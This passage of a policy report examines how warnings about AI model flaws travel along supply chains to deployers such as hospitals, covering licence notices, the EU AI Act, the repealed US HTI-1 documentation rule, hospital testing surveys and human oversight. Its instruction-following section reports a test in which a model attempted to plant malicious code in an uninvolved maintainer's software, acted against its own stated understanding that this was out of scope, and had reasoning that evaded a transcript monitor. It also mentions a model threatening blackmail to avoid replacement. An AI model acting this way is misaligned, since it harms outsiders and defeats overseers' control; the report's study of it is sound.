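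A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), distinguished notices missing at the source from notices that somebody failed to pass on. It examined models labelled with permissive licences, which still require users to keep the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing for 95.8% of the models, so most users had nothing complete to pass on. But when a model came with both the text and the notice, only 5.75% of applications kept the notice. General carelessness about licences cannot explain this, because 74.2% of the applications had the required text and notice for their own code.

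Sometimes the record of where a model came from disappears as well. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes speech models for Central Kurdish adapted from a model whose licence bans commercial use. Neither the pages for the new models nor those for their data mentioned this, though both had room to. A company could therefore build a commercial product on one of the models without knowing about the ban. A warning about dropped negations would probably be even more likely to get lost, because such warnings, unlike licence terms, usually have no legal force.

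### When the model changes and the document does not

A warning can reach a deployer intact and still be out of date. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o and then withdrew it, so ChatGPT users received a different model twice in four days. If the hospital had tested a summariser that followed such updates automatically, its test results would have described a model it was no longer using. Developers often let API customers choose a fixed version, which solves the problem until they retire that version. Hopkins and colleagues add that an integrator may be unable to reverse the effects of an upstream change, even if it notices them.

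Further training also makes the original model card out of date, and it can weaken the developer's safeguards. Flaws can pass to new models without the warning, as the sentiment classifier that Protect AI flagged shows. People had made 24 new models from it, and only four had switched to a safer file format. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so they had no warning of their own.

Companies can also miss connections between their own suppliers. A firm usually knows who its suppliers are but not who supplies them. The integrator might buy a collection of medical notes to test the summariser without knowing that the developer had already trained the model on the same notes. The test results would then be misleadingly good, and somebody would have to compare the two suppliers' documents to find the problem.

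System prompts, the model's standing instructions, are even harder to trace. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes how they build up in layers. The developer writes the basic instructions, the integrator adds its own, and other companies in between may add more. Each company can usually see only its own layer, and the end user sees none of them. Asking the model doesn't help much, because some system prompts tell it to keep its instructions confidential, including one that Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service suggests to its customers.

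One study tested whether the position of information matters by giving six commercial models 50 descriptions of their audience, such as a Christian or a person with a disability, in either the system prompt or the user's message. All six models described groups of people with more bias when the description was in the system prompt, and the difference was greater for larger models. When the models ranked people for scarce resources, putting the description in the system prompt could also shift the rankings further from those they gave without demographic information.

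If the summariser's integrator put details such as a patient's age or disability into the system prompt, the summaries might differ from those in the developer's tests, even with the same model and the same notes. The hospital could not learn this from the model card, and its own logs might not show the prompt. The integrator could share its part of the instructions with the hospital, but not the parts it cannot see.

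### Contracts between suppliers

The EU's AI Act relies partly on contracts to get information to the companies that need it. Under Article 25(4), the provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a model, tool, service or component for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models are open. The Digital Omnibus postponed this duty along with other high-risk rules, so it will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

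*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) examines how this could work in practice. Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a think tank, in a series that received support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft, and he argues for limits on what suppliers must do. His main concern is that the article mentions only direct agreements between the provider of the high-risk system and its suppliers. That works if the integrator buys its model directly from the developer, but an integrator that builds on Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's models, may have no contract with OpenAI. It may not know who all its upstream suppliers are, and they may not know that their components are in a high-risk system. The problem is worst for AI agents that choose their tools as they work, because they may connect to a web service for only a few seconds.

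Schnurr therefore recommends passing information along the chain, with each company dealing only with its own suppliers and customers. This fits companies' existing contracts and spares a small integrator from negotiating with firms it has never heard of. But information can get lost at each additional company. If each of three companies passed on 80% of the relevant warnings, only 0.8³ ≈ 51% would reach the hospital. The article also says little about what suppliers further up the chain owe one another, so Schnurr wants regulators to clarify this. Beyond this legal gap, Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025) observe in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* that companies in AI supply chains often depend on others that are anonymous to them, and that responsibility for harm easily disperses among them.

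The agreements could contain more useful information than the list in Annex XII. Schnurr suggests that suppliers may need to share test results, possible errors, how performance varies between settings, and what makes it worse. Under such an agreement, an integrator could ask how often the model drops negations. Schnurr proposes publishing general information, sharing sensitive results privately, and giving the most sensitive details to a regulator or a trusted third party, although the article does not currently provide for the last of these. He also thinks suppliers should notify integrators of updates and new risks without waiting for a request, because integrators cannot ask about changes they don't know about.

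Schnurr would also let suppliers avoid the duty by clearly ruling out high-risk uses, unless they knew about and accepted such a use. This would protect a small toolmaker that didn't know its product was in a medical device. It would also let a developer exclude medical uses in its terms and leave the integrator to find another model.

### Who documents a modified model

If the integrator trains the model further on medical notes, someone should update the documentation, but EU law often doesn't require anyone to. Under the AI Act's recitals, a company that modifies a general-purpose model needs to document only its modification, for example by adding information about the new training data to the existing documentation. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 narrow this duty further. As a rule of thumb, they treat the company as the provider of a new model only if the modification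 uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

Few integrators come near that threshold. For a given model, the computing power needed for training is roughly proportional to the amount of text. If a developer trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process, an integrator could therefore train it on another 5 trillion before reaching the threshold. An integrator with 100 million tokens of medical notes would use one fifty-thousandth of that amount. The integrator could change how the model handles negations without having any duty to disclose the change in a model card.

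The integrator's main duties to document the change would then come from the rules for high-risk systems, which require it to describe the finished product, but the summariser might not count as high-risk. The hospital can acquire those duties too, because under Article 25 an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use becomes the provider of a high-risk system. If the hospital's personnel department started using a general-purpose chatbot to rank job applicants, the hospital would probably have to produce technical documentation for a system it had not built. The chatbot's supplier would have to provide information and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

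## Whether deployers read, understand and test

Even if the warning about dropped negations reaches the hospital intact and matches the version of the model in use, somebody there has to read it, work out what it means for the hospital's own notes and, ideally, test the summariser on a sample of them. The best evidence on whether this happens comes from American hospitals. From January 2025 a federal rule required the makers of their record software to document its predictive tools, and the government also surveyed hospitals about their testing. The government repealed the rule in October 2026, partly because it had seen no sign that anyone was reading the documents.

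### Model cards inside hospital software

Electronic health record software holds patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a voluntary programme to certify it. According to the California Department of Justice (2026), nearly all general hospitals outside the federal government use certified software, so ONC's conditions apply to almost the whole market.

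In January 2024 ONC published a rule known as HTI-1, which extended those conditions to AI. A year later, certified software with a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), had to offer its users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them:

- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and the patients it is for
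- its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- how the developer will maintain and monitor it

This is much closer to what a hospital needs than the EU's Annex XII. But developers had to supply the information only for tools that came as part of their own product, so a summariser from a separate firm would usually not have been covered. They could also mark some items as unavailable, including validation on outside data. HTI-1 separately required developers to manage the risks of their predictive tools, an upstream safeguard that did not depend on anyone reading the documentation.

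On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the attributes first appeared on hospital screens, ONC proposed to repeal both requirements. The final rule, HTI-5, came out on 26 October 2026, and the repeal takes effect on 28 December. ONC kept this repeal but dropped many of its other planned cuts. It had planned to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, but it removed 14 and revised seven (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). Developers also no longer have to review and update the information or their risk management (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The $1.55 billion in that title is the estimated saving from the whole rule.

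### The agency's reasons

ONC explained its thinking in the proposed rule, which it published in the Federal Register (2025). It cited an executive order against regulations that hold back AI, and gave four further reasons:

1. Most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the attributes. ONC had "no publicly available evidence" that a single doctor, nurse or administrator had opened, recorded or changed one.
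2. The expected benefits had not appeared. In 2024 ONC had estimated that better information could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose more accurate sepsis tools.
3. The rule treated companies unequally, because technology firms that sold similar tools outside certified software did not have to comply.
4. Developers said that the requirements were burdensome and discouraged innovation.

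The claim about clinicians comes from a letter by the EHR Association, a trade group for the companies that had to supply the attributes. The EHR Association (2026) later said it was pleased that the final rule adopted a number of recommendations that it and others had made. The group had an interest in the outcome, but Nonalgorithmic, which criticises the repeal, agrees that few clinicians read the attributes at the bedside. For example, a nurse who has just received a sepsis alert is unlikely to stop and look up the training data.

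The lack of public evidence proves less than ONC suggested. Hospitals and software companies hold the records of who opened which screen, and HTI-1 gave them little reason to publish any. In the same document, ONC cited usage figures for a different function, including that customers of Epic, a leading supplier of record software, had reconciled 66 million medications. That figure came from vendors' test reports for 2024, which could not have covered hospital use of the attributes because they only reached users in 2025.

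Some invented figures show how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose a reader began by thinking it equally likely that hospital committees used the attributes and that they did not. If committees did use them, there was perhaps a 20% chance that somebody would publish evidence of it within the first year. The probability that they used them, given that no evidence appeared, is then

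(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 44%,

which is only slightly below the starting point of 50%. ONC's second reason has a similar weakness, since it judged a ten-year estimate after one year. But the repeal's opponents also lacked a study showing that the attributes had improved any hospital's choices. California's objection did not cite one.

### Committees as readers

According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of the public comments opposed the repeal, and some argued that the attributes had never been mainly for clinicians, but for the people who govern, buy and check the hospital's software. The regulation partly supports this. According to ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024), "a limited set of identified users" was to configure the tools according to their roles, which suggests administrators more than ward staff. AHIMA's *ONC Decision Support Interventions Certification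 Criteria*, from the professional body for health information managers, likewise described the attributes as a way for organisations to judge whether a tool is fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe.

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) found that 66% of hospitals using predictive AI had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it. It is much less clear how often these committees read the attributes. *ONC HTI-1*, an appendix to an online handbook, makes the attributes a required item on its checklist for new clinical AI tools. It also says that the rule led several major academic hospitals to adopt model cards, but gives no source for this.

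California's letter reports a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90% of some 150 respondents rated transparency as important. Members of such a group probably care about transparency more than most hospitals do, and they may value documentation without reading it. However, 36 health systems later adopted the coalition's own model cards, which no federal rule required them to use.

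ONC could have settled much of this by asking hospitals. It funds the yearly survey of hospital technology that Chang and colleagues took their figures from, and a question about whether anyone had consulted the attributes when choosing a tool would have provided direct evidence. The proposed rule cites no such question. The episode supports the view that documents shown to clinicians during care go mostly unread, though the evidence is largely the claims of the companies that wrote the documents. It provides almost no evidence about committees and none about patients.

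ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), argues that lower barriers to certification will increase competition and give hospitals more choice. Akerlof's used-car example gives reason to doubt this, because more choice helps little if buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts. A chain of 50 hospitals could probably insist on that, but a single rural hospital has less bargaining power. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act still requires the rural hospital to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use factors such as race, sex or disability, and California argues that this will be harder without the documents.

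### How many hospitals test their tools

A hospital can compensate for poor documents, or check good ones, by testing a tool on data from its own patients. In the ONC-funded survey, the person who knows most about each hospital's technology, usually the chief information officer, reports what share of the hospital's predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". Separate questions cover accuracy, bias and, since 2024, evaluation after the tool goes into use. The possible answers are all, most, some, few, none and don't know.

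In 2024, 71% of hospitals that answered used predictive AI, up from 66% in 2023. The testing figures below cover only the hospitals that used it (1,696 in 2023 and 1,587 in 2024).

| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
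| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |

A 2025 study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* used the 2023 survey and reported that 61% of these hospitals had tested for accuracy and 44% for bias. These percentages nearly match the shares that tested all or most of their models in 2023, so the comparable figures for 2024 are 71% and 57%, not 82% and 74%. Testing became more thorough from 2023 to 2024, but the share of hospitals that did any testing hardly changed.

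The true level of testing may be lower than these figures suggest. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and although the researchers weighted the answers for size, ownership and location, hospitals that are proud of their AI may have been more likely to reply. The survey did not define a good test, so an officer could honestly count a validation run on the hospital's data by the vendor, or one done by a sister hospital. Another 15% did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether it had tested them for bias.

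Small, remote and independent hospitals test their models least. The table shows the shares of hospitals that tested all or most of their models in 2024.

| Type of hospital | Accuracy | Bias | After going into use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access (under 25 beds, far from other hospitals) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
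| All other hospitals | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |
| Uses the leading record software | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Uses other record software | 52% | 45% | 49% |

The gap between hospitals that belong to a system and independent ones also grew between 2023 and 2024, as accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% in system members but fell from 44% to 41% in independent hospitals. Independent hospitals use predictive AI much less (37%, against 86% of system members), so fewer of their patients are exposed to untested tools than a reader might infer from the table. For-profit hospitals' high figures may reflect a few large owners that test centrally for all their sites.

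Small hospitals can learn less from testing, even if they have skilled staff. If one checks 200 summaries against the original notes, and the summariser reverses a negation in 40 of every 10,000 summaries, the hospital has a 0.996²⁰⁰ ≈ 45% chance of seeing no such errors. If 20 of the 200 summaries are for patients from a minority group, and the summariser makes this error twice as often for them, the hospital has only a 15% chance of seeing even one error in those 20. This may partly explain why fewer hospitals test for bias than for accuracy.

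These surveys predate the source attributes, so they cannot show whether the documents led to more testing. They do show that many hospitals could not have relied on their own testing instead.

### California's inquiry

In August 2022 California's attorney general began asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in the decision tools they bought. The California Department of Justice described the results in its February 2026 letter opposing the repeal. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was ethical and unbiased. They generally knew little about how vendors had built their models, because the vendors treated this information as a trade secret. Some hospitals had removed race from the data, but reported no test of whether this reduced bias.

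The letter does not give the number of hospitals or their individual answers, and its purpose was to defend the documentation rule. Its findings may also weaken the case for documentation, because hospitals that accept a vendor's general assurance might accept a model card in the same way. But they could hardly examine information that vendors had refused to give them.

The best-known case in the letter shows why a reader needs more than access. In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the United States used to choose patients for extra care. It used the predicted cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Because Black patients tend to have less access to care, less is spent on them, and the algorithm gave them lower risk scores than equally sick White patients. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients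 among those flagged for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A model card could have truthfully stated that the algorithm predicted future costs. To see the danger, a reader would have had to know that cost is a poor proxy for illness and that the error falls mainly on one group. Removing race from the data would not have helped, because the algorithm did not use race. The researchers then worked with the developer to change the model to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%. Hospitals could benefit from this change without having to interpret anything.

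The letter also mentions a Texas settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospital staff, as in this report's example. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000 to hospitals. The Texas attorney general alleged in 2024 that its figures were probably inaccurate, and the company settled while denying wrongdoing. To confirm such a rate with 95% confidence, a hospital would need to check about 300,000 summaries without finding a severe error, far more than most hospitals could manage. A gross exaggeration is much easier to catch. A check of 1,000 summaries would almost certainly find at least one severe error if the true rate were 40 in 10,000.

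### The Epic sepsis model

The history of one sepsis model shows what a capable hospital can find. The model, sold by Epic, monitored patients' records and scored each patient's risk of sepsis. By 2021 hundreds of American hospitals were using it. Epic's own documents reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would give 0.5.

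Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in 2021. They found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert level they studied, the model raised an alarm for 18% of all hospital stays but still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. Sepsis occurred in 6.6% of stays, the model caught 33% of those cases, and it wrongly flagged 17% of the other patients. The share of alarms that were correct was therefore

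(0.33 × 0.066) / (0.33 × 0.066 + 0.17 × 0.934) ≈ 12%,

so doctors would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

Much of the difference between the two results came from timing. When the Michigan researchers also counted scores from up to three hours after sepsis had begun, the AUC rose to 0.80, within the range that Epic had reported. By then the patient's record often contains signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, so an alert adds little. To know whether the "0.76 to 0.83" in the documentation described a useful early warning, a hospital would have needed the document to explain what counted as a correct prediction, and somebody who understood why that mattered.

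Epic objected that the study had left out the tuning hospitals do before they use the model. If so, the model's safety depended on work by each customer, and the 2024 survey suggests many customers would not have done it. In October 2022 the news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. The company changed its definition of when sepsis begins to one closer to common practice, and began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

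A university hospital with its own data scientists, not the documentation, uncovered this problem, years after other hospitals had started using the tool. The other hospitals benefited because the researchers published their findings and the developer then changed the model for everyone. Independent testing by deployers can therefore be valuable even if most of them never test. But because the benefit here depended on the developer changing the model, this case is a poor argument for letting developers document flaws instead of fixing them.

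### Experiments on whether information changes decisions

Few experiments have given deployers a model card and measured what they did next. The closest large test is part of a 2024 Hugging Face study by Liang and colleagues, who wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had poor cards or none. Downloads of those models then rose moderately. The better cards influenced people's choices, but more downloads do not mean that users avoided the models' weaknesses. The increase could add to harm if a good card makes users more confident in a model than is justified.

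Evidence from medicine is more encouraging about documents that help people choose. In 2009 Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch published two randomised trials of a "drug facts box", a one-page table that shows how often patients did well or had side effects with and without a drug. In one trial, people compared two heartburn drugs, and 68% of those who saw the boxes chose the more effective one, against 31% of those who saw the drugs' actual advertisements. The box worked because it gave comparable numbers for both products, prepared by researchers who weren't selling either. A hospital choosing between two summarisers could use the same kind of table to compare how often each one reverses a negation, but very few model cards provide anything close to this.

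Information is less helpful when people have to use it case by case. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some participants could see how the model weighed each feature, such as the number of bathrooms, while others saw only its estimate. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its estimates, but they did not follow its good estimates any more closely. They were also worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

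Clinicians had similar trouble in a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in which 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute breathing problems. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. A standard AI model raised it by about 3 percentage points, while a deliberately biased model lowered it by about 11. The study also tested explanations that highlighted the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on, which would have let an attentive reader see that the biased model was using the wrong part of the image. With these explanations, the biased model still lowered accuracy by about 9 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance.

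Changing how the product presents its output can do more. Adam and colleagues (2022) had 438 clinicians and 516 other people decide whether to send medical help or the police to a person in a mental health crisis. A biased model that recommended the police more often for Black or Muslim men swayed both groups. When the same model flagged a risk of violence without recommending an action, it did not affect their decisions. For the summariser, this suggests marking an uncertain phrase on the screen may protect more patients than a paragraph about uncertainty in the manual. The integrator controls the screen, so the marking would be a safeguard built into the product.

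All these studies used hypothetical cases or measured something other than harm. Most also tested one person making a quick decision, but a purchasing committee has weeks to decide and can ask questions. The drug facts box is probably a better guide to what a committee could do with good documents, and the X-ray study to what a ward doctor would do with them.

### Long documents and scarce skills

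The documents that frontier developers publish are much longer than a facts box. Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card as a record of one or two pages. Anthropic's model card for the Claude 3 family had 42 pages in March 2024. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had 120 pages in May 2025, and the one for Claude Mythos Preview had more than 200 in April 2026. Other developers have published shorter documents, such as Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had six pages in April 2025.

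The 120-page card takes more than three hours to read, at 400 words a page and 240 words a minute. The hospital's committee would have to read a new card whenever the integrator changed models. Staff could save most of that time by using an AI tool to search the card for anything about summaries. They would then depend on the tool, itself a language model, to report the documented faults accurately, though for a single question they could check the passage themselves.

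People do read long system cards. The card for Claude Opus 4 described a test in which the model threatened to expose a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being replaced, and news media around the world reported it. Researchers, journalists and regulators can read a long document and pass on what matters, much as the Michigan study informed other hospitals. But they are likely to pass on the dramatic findings first, and a slightly higher rate of dropped negations in abbreviated notes would probably not make the news.

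Outside health care, many deployers lack the skills for much simpler tasks. The UK government department DSIT reported in 2024 that about 44% of businesses had a basic gap in cyber security skills, meaning that the person in charge of cyber security was not confident about tasks such as setting up a firewall. Free guidance on firewalls is easy to find, so these firms did not lack instructions. A firm without these basic skills is unlikely to work out from a test score how a model will handle its customers' data.

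In public bodies, documents may never reach a trained reader. Researchers who interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities for a 2025 study of how cities buy AI found that some tools bypassed formal purchasing, where officials would normally review them. A department might accept a free trial, or an existing supplier might add an AI feature to software the city already had. The hospital's summariser could arrive the same way, as a new button in the record system after a routine update.

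Large banks show that deployers can acquire the necessary skills. In 2011 American bank regulators issued guidance on the models that banks use for tasks such as scoring loans. They told banks to validate the models they bought as well as those they built, to get test results from vendors, and to keep enough knowledge in-house to cope if a vendor stopped supporting its model. If a vendor kept its methods secret, banks were to rely more on testing the model's outputs. Chang and colleagues compare hospitals' AI committees to this system, in which operating staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a model. But bank examiners could also ask to see the results, and a bank that uses a model to approve loans usually has people whose main job is to find its faults. Few independent hospitals could afford such a team for a tool that summarizes notes.

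## Whether oversight tools give deployers control

A bank's validation team can show that a vendor's model is unreliable, but it cannot repair a model that runs on the vendor's servers. The hospital has the same problem. Even if its committee has read the warning about dropped negations and confirmed the problem on the hospital's own notes, the warning can replace the developer's extra training only if the hospital has some way to cut the misleading summaries from 40 in 10,000 to 10.

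### What a deployer can change

Deployers may have up to six means of control, although the integrator decides how many of them reach the hospital.

| Means of control | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the model | Ask it to copy negative findings word for word | Guarantee that the model complies |
| Filters | Block recognisable content, such as another patient's name | Spot a false statement that looks normal, such as "sign of a fracture" |
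| Permissions | Keep the product off the web and out of the prescription system | Improve the summaries that it is allowed to write |
| Logs and monitoring | Help staff to trace a bad summary and count corrections | Reveal errors that nobody noticed, or undo harm |
| Human review | Stop a bad summary before a doctor relies on it | Work quickly if the reviewer has to reread all the notes |
| Switching off | End every risk from the product at once | Tell the hospital when to do it |

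The hospital has the most control over where people use the summariser and the least over what it writes. Restricting its use can be very effective if the documentation is precise. Suppose the model card reported that 36 of the 40 errors occurred in heavily abbreviated notes, which make up 3,000 of every 10,000. If the hospital stopped summarising those notes, 4 errors would remain in 7,000 summaries, or about 6 in 10,000. That is fewer than with the developer's extra training, so the documentation would replace that training, although doctors would have to read 3,000 sets of notes themselves. This approach fails if the errors are spread evenly, and few model cards are this specific.

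### Instructions to the model

The integrator could also instruct the model never to drop a negation. How reliably a model follows instructions depends on its training, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested that reliability in a very different setting. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the moment before the attack in a simulation with no internet access.

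On long tasks, the software periodically replaces the model's history with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then let the model continue for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it about the maintainer and the scope of the test.

- With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run.
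- After about four edits, when the researchers asked, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person.
- When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The information changed the model's answers but not its actions, while the explicit ban stopped most attacks. With only 25 runs, the true rate under the ban could plausibly be between 3% and 31%. At the observed rate of 12%, an organisation that ran ten such tasks would have a 72% chance of at least one attack. The researchers point out that such a ban would often be in the system prompt or the user's message, where a model might follow it more reliably. But an integrator can only forbid actions it has thought of, as the false police tip in Philadelphia showed.

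The same results should worry anyone who evaluates a model by asking it questions. Mythos 5 often gave the right answer about a situation and then did the wrong thing in that situation. Other models did this too, to a lesser extent.

In a second experiment, AISI tested eight models on 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. The researchers also read the models' reasoning to see why the models stopped when they did.

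| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
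| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

All eight models faced the same scenarios, so the large differences came from the models. An integrator could have reduced the risk far more by choosing a different model than by adding facts to its instructions. The newest model was not necessarily the safest, because the rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% to 7% to 32% over three releases.

Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 attacked much less, but they also raised the possibility much more often that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they behave as their developer intends. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether the later models had become safer or better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra's attack rate is also hard to interpret, because the model stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. An integrator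 that picked a model from this table would be relying partly on behaviour that might not carry over to real use.

The reasons in the last column suggest that limiting a model's permissions works better than giving it instructions. Some models that did not hold back on ethical grounds still failed because of practical barriers, such as being unable to open an account on a code-sharing site. A deployer can create similar barriers, for example by blocking the product's web access.

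Logs are less dependable. When Mythos 5 attacked, it often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. AISI reports that the monitor Anthropic used to scan transcripts afterwards would probably not have flagged similar behaviour in one of Anthropic's incidents, because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the replay runs with an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. AISI's researchers could read the full reasoning, but many commercial services show customers only a summary or none of it.

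### What the law expects of human reviewers

The EU's AI Act relies heavily on people to catch what the other controls miss. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

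Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it has reason to think the system is dangerous. Both articles belong to the high-risk rules that the Digital Omnibus postponed, so no hospital has to comply before December 2027.

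In 2022, the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight of algorithms used by governments, and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also argued that the policies do harm by making flawed tools seem safe and by letting agencies and vendors blame the person who was supposed to oversee them. Green would require an agency to show evidence that its planned oversight works before it adopts a tool.

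Recent experiments mostly support his first point. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. These doctors averaged 73%, compared with 85% for those with accurate suggestions, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' general knowledge of automation bias, which is roughly what Article 14 asks for, did not fully protect them.

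Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) found a stronger effect in hiring when they asked 528 people to choose between job applicants with the help of a simulated AI system. When people worked alone or with an unbiased system, they chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. An employer that relied on its managers to correct such a tool would have removed very little of its bias.

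The design of human review also affects how many AI errors it catches. Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 people an annotation task with suggestions from an AI system, and required some of them to correct any error they reported. These participants engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than the others. A hospital that made doctors rewrite every faulty AI summary might therefore receive fewer reports of faults. Participants who were sceptical of AI found errors more reliably, so a hospital might benefit from including some sceptics among its reviewers.

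### How good a reviewer would have to be

Suppose the summariser makes e errors in 10,000 summaries, staff check a share r of them, and a checker notices a share c of the errors. The number left is

e(1 − rc).

To cut errors from 40 to 10, the share of summaries that staff check, multiplied by the share of errors they notice in those summaries, must be at least 0.75. Staff who checked every summary would have to notice at least three-quarters of the errors. Staff who checked fewer than three-quarters of the summaries could not reach the target even if they noticed every error in the ones they checked.

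Noticing three-quarters of the errors is hard, because people tend to miss things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The summariser's errors are rarer, at 0.4%. If reviewers missed 30% of them, 12 would remain, slightly more than with the extra training. Doctors reading notes may do better or worse than volunteers searching pictures, and a small difference could change which option leaves fewer errors.

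The review would also be slow. If comparing a summary with its notes took three minutes, checking 10,000 summaries would take 500 hours and prevent about 28 errors, or one for every 18 hours of work. Showing the original sentence beside each negative finding would cut that time considerably, but the integrator would have to build that feature.

### Medicare's pilot in Texas

Human review has changed many decisions in one large public programme. Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people, traditionally pays for most procedures without approving them first. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot called WISeR in six states. Doctors there must request approval for more than a dozen services, and private companies use AI to assess the requests. A human clinician must review every denial.

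In Texas, the contractor Cohere Health approved 62% of requests on first submission and 84% after its physicians had reviewed them, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*, citing Washington Post Intelligence. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that were not approved at first, which Nonalgorithmic describes as reviewers reversing more than half of what the machine did not approve.

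"Reversing" may be too strong a word, because software that can approve a request but cannot refuse one may pass on everything it is unsure about, which would not be an error. The head of Humata, another contractor, told KFF Health News that the company's system gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of the cases where the clinical data supports approval (*Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). The comparable figure for Texas would be 62 out of 84, or 74%, if the physicians' decisions were right. Either way, the review was essential, because if the first result had been final, 22 requests in every 100 would have failed although a physician thought they should succeed.

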